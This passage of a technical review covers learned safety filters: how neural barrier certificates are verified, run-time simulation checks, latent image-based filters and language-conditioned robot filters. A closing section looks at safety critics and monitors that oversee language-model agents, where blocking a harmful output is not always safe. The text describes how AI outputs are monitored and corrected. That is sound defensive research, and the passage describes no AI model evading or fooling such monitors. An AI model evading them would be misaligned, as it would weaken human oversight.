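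Their exact condition therefore also covers the places where regions meet. There, some action must move the state into one of the neighbouring regions without lowering h in that region. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Cover the state space with boxes, and use cheap bounds on the network's output to discard boxes that the boundary cannot cross.
2. List the linear regions in the remaining boxes and the places where they meet.
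3. In each of these, search for a boundary state that has no suitable action within the actuators' limits.
4. Check that the safe set contains no failures.

If the searches find no such state, every policy that obeys the barrier is safe. Earlier methods checked only one policy, so they could reject a valid barrier if that policy was poorly chosen.

The main obstacle to exact verification is the number of regions. A single layer of 64 units can divide a space with three state variables into at most 43,745 regions. With ten state variables, the limit is about 184 billion. Only regions near the boundary matter, but *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) still describes listing them as computationally demanding. It adds a training term that reduces the number of regions at the boundary and uses approximations that settle many regions with little computation. In simulations, these changes made verification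 significantly more efficient without making the barriers worse. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives another exact condition and an algorithm that can prove a barrier valid or find a counterexample.

A successful check proves the certificate valid only for the model of the dynamics. If a car's brakes are weaker than in the model, the proof doesn't apply to that car. Verification also doesn't measure how much of the true safe set the certificate includes.

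### Simulating the safe policy before each action

A filter can also avoid relying on the critic's numbers. In 2021, Hsu and colleagues treated their learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" for reach-avoid problems, in which the system has to reach a target without failing. Before each action, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action, followed by the learned safe policy.
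2. If the simulation reaches the target without a failure, the system carries out the action.
3. Otherwise the system follows the safe policy, which the last successful simulation has already shown to work from the current state.

If the first state passes the check and the simulator is accurate, the system cannot fail. As with the learned backup policies described earlier, a badly trained policy only makes the filter more restrictive. The check removed all false successes for the team's two simulated cars, but it still had false-failure rates of 4.8% and 2.5%.

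Errors in the simulator now matter instead. If the simulated brakes are 10% too strong, the simulator predicts that the car can stop from 20 m/s within 36.4 m. The filter would accept that distance, but the real car would hit the wall at about 6 m/s.

Opponents and disturbances cause a similar problem, because a simulation only shows what happens against the behaviour it includes. In a pursuit game, Hsu and colleagues trained an attacker to reach a target and a defender to catch the attacker. They then replaced the learned defender with an extensive search over its possible action sequences. The search found a way to stop the attacker in 33% of the tested states where the attacker had won in simulation. The attacker had won partly because the learned defender played badly.

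### A filter with a known model and one without

The 2026 method of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* also simulates a learned backup policy at run time, but it turns the results into constraints on the next action. Its proof rests on several assumptions:

- The dynamics are known and deterministic, and the controls enter the equations linearly.
- A small base set and a controller that keeps the system inside it have already been certified.
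- Every episode starts in a state from which the backup policy can reach the base set in time.
- The controller acts often enough that the checks also cover the time between its actions.

In both tests, the system had to follow a path designed to leave the safe region. The table compares a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one.

| | Lane keeping | Quadrotor loop |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 3 | 10 |
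| Safety limit | 1.8 m from lane centre, heading within 60° | Height of 3 m |
| Path to follow | Swings 2.5 m to each side | Loop that reaches 3.5 m |
| States that can recover, hand-designed policy | 0.23 of the test measure | 60% of task-relevant states |
| States that can recover, learned policy | 0.33 of the test measure | 84% of task-relevant states |
| Tracking error, hand-designed policy | 0.97 m | 1.34 m |
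| Tracking error, learned policy | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |
| Safe episodes, either policy | 100% | 100% |

Each result covers ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. In a separate lane-keeping test with a longer backup horizon, the certified set covered 98.18% of the maximal safe set on the cross-section the researchers examined. So learning can recover most of the safe states that a weak hand-designed policy leaves out.

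No episode was safe when the researchers removed the constraints from the trained quadrotor policy. Adding the constraints only after training made every episode safe but tracking 41–45% worse. On one graphics processor, the quadrotor's controller took 0.62 milliseconds per decision with only the height limit and 0.82 milliseconds with two walls added.

Kim and Kim make almost the opposite assumptions about what the designer knows. Their filter needs only the actuators' limits, regular observations and a measured signal that is zero or above when the system is safe. It does not need equations of motion, though the theory assumes that the controls enter the unknown dynamics linearly and that the safety value is smooth.

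One network learns the safety value V, and another learns how each control affects its rate of change. The filter then solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that here finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one. An action is allowed if

estimated rate of change of V + αV ≥ 0,

which is the continuous-time form of the one-step condition. If no action qualifies, the filter takes the one that raises the estimated value fastest.

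Their convergence proofs cover one network at a time. The value update is a contraction if the value's estimated rate of change stays fixed, and the rate update is a contraction if the value stays fixed. Both change during training, so the two theorems together do not prove that joint training converges, although slowly updated copies of the networks reduce this problem. The discount factor per step rises from about 0.905 to 0.9999. Even at 0.9999, an exact solution could miss failures about 6,900 steps away if the margins are 1 and −1.

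On a double integrator, the learned values closely matched the exact solution at four different time steps. Kim and Kim also counted how often the quadratic program had no solution in a million calls. This never happened on the double integrator or on two inverted pendulums, but it happened in 0.2343% of calls on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose foot contacts break the smoothness assumption.

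A count of zero shows that the two networks agreed at the visited states, but these counts do not measure safety directly. For example, a critic that gave every state the same positive value would always leave the filter an allowed action, even though the filter would never prevent a failure. The reinforcement learning results are stronger evidence. Learners with the filter had significantly fewer failures and reached higher rewards faster than the baselines, but they still had some failures during training.

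### Safety critics for camera images

All these checks need a state with known variables, such as position and speed. Such a state is hard to write down for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, because it would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace the hand-written state with one learned from camera images. They call the result a latent safety filter.

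Training has three stages:

1. A world model learns from recordings. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and its transition model predicts how an action changes z.
2. A classifier learns a margin g(z) from images labelled as safe or failed. It is negative where it detects a failure.
3. A safety critic and a safe policy learn inside the world model with the discounted safety update described earlier. In the simplest test, each imagined run starts from a recorded image and lasts only 25 steps, so that the predictions do not drift far from the data.

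The world model and the classifier serve as the initial guess, and the recordings replace exploration. Even a perfect critic would be correct only about the system simulated by the world model. If the recordings contain no spills, the world model cannot predict one, and the critic cannot learn which states lead to one.

The first test used a simulated car with three state variables, so the team could compute the exact safe set on a grid. The car moved at constant speed and had to steer around a circular obstacle. The team trained the world model on 2,000 recordings of random driving. The table compares a critic that received images and the car's heading with one that received the true state.

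| | True state | Images and heading |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states classified as safe, share of all states | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Safe states classified as unsafe, share of all states | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Starts from which the safe policy avoided the obstacle | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

An exact controller could have stayed safe from all 250 starting states. The image-based critic classified fewer unsafe states as safe, but its policy failed more often, so an accurate safety boundary is not enough to keep the system safe if the recovery policy is weak.

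To test the effect of missing data, the researchers trained another world model on recordings without any right turns. The critic classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right. The gap in the data made the safe set too small, as the missing half of the braking force did in the earlier car example.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a green block between two red ones without knocking them over. With the filter, a red block fell in 20% of runs instead of 36%, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. An alternative critic, which estimated the risk of failure, was very sensitive to its threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, red blocks fell in 28% of runs. Lowering it to 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the robot then failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

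Nakamura and colleagues then tested the method on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. The data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. A deliberately poor task policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. The filter did not interfere with a good task policy.

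The same filter also worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the transition model had learned the motion of only one kind of bag. A filter can therefore fail on an object that resembles those it was trained on.

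In the arm experiments, the filter required a value above 0.4 in simulation and above 0.3 on the real robot, instead of above zero. These margins allow for numerical errors and delays, but they are not based on a measured limit on the critic's error. Nakamura's team states that the method has no formal assurance, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the critic can combine.

### New instructions and new robots

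A latent filter normally has to be retrained when the definition of failure changes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) instead gives the critic a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box". The method does not use a world model. A pretrained robot model turns the images and text into features, and the critic learns from runs in a simulator, which also supplies the true margins. The table gives results over 50 scenes per task.

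| Task | Measure | No filter | Filter with true state | Filter with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Runs with a collision | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Moving a block | Success | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping a table | Runs with a collision | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping a table | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks | Blocks grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |

The filter clearly responds to the instruction, but it is far from ensuring safety. Better vision alone would not solve this, because nearly half the runs in the first two tasks had a collision even when the filter was given the exact position of every object. In a separate test, the task policy drove the robot straight at the named obstacle. While moving a block, the robot hit obstacles included in the filter's training in 26% of runs and new ones in 52%.

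Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether general vision-language models could replace the hand-written margin by classifying images as safe or as failures. The most accurate of eleven models correctly labelled 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. Another correctly labelled 85.6% of the failures but mislabelled 64% of the safe images. A critic trained on the first model's labels would learn to treat many failures as safe, and more training runs would not correct this.

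A month later, *CrossSafe* trained a single critic for several two-armed robots. It also uses features from a pretrained robot model and learns in a simulator. The researchers trained each version on four robots and tested it on those four and a fifth. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on the training robots and to 49.8% on the new one. When each robot was the new one, the share fell for four of the five, but for a robot called Piper it rose from 51.6% to 56.0%.

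The discount factor may explain some of the remaining collisions. At the paper's value of 0.9, an exact critic with margins of 1 and −1 would miss an inevitable failure seven steps away, or 0.28 seconds at the robot's control rate. The filter also intervenes only when the learned value falls below zero, which leaves no buffer against errors in that value. The researchers propose calibrating the critic with conformal prediction or a related method in future work.

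### Safety values for a language model's outputs

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same approach to language models that act on a user's behalf. Most guardrails for these models classify a proposed output and block it if it looks harmful. Blocking is not always safe. For example, a car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the model refuses to steer. They therefore train both a critic that predicts the consequences of an output and a policy that replaces unsafe outputs.

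The state encodes the recent text the model has received and produced. The margin comes from the outcome in the outside world, not the wording. In a driving simulation, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In an online shop, it is the user's budget minus the total price of the cart. The researchers fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters using the discounted safety update.

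In the driving task, each model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows what happened when each model controlled the car by itself.

| Model | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Safety policy trained on text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
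| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models are from 2025 or earlier, so these results do not show how current models would perform. The more lasting finding is that the critic overestimated its policy's ability to recover. It correctly accepted 99% of the actions from which the policy could recover, but rejected only 56% of those from which the policy failed.

Pandya and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause immediate failure. Adding a good recovery policy to this monitor barely improved the success rate, because the monitor often raised the alarm too late for recovery. The critic trained on long-term outcomes intervened earlier. The same critic-based filter gave the highest success rate with each of several task models.

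In the shopping task, the model had to bring the cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model without safety training. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven. With only eight carts, these differences could easily be due to chance.

In a third test, the model could only give advice to a simulated driver, which was another language model. When the model gave advice only at moments the critic rated as risky, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. The failure rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, with a driver that responded only to urgent warnings.

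The method needs a simulator that can reliably classify outcomes as safe or unsafe. A shop can compute the total price of a shopping cart exactly, but many language model tasks have no comparable measure of harm or simulator of what the user will do next. The filter is also trained on one fixed definition of failure, so a user with different limits would need a new filter.
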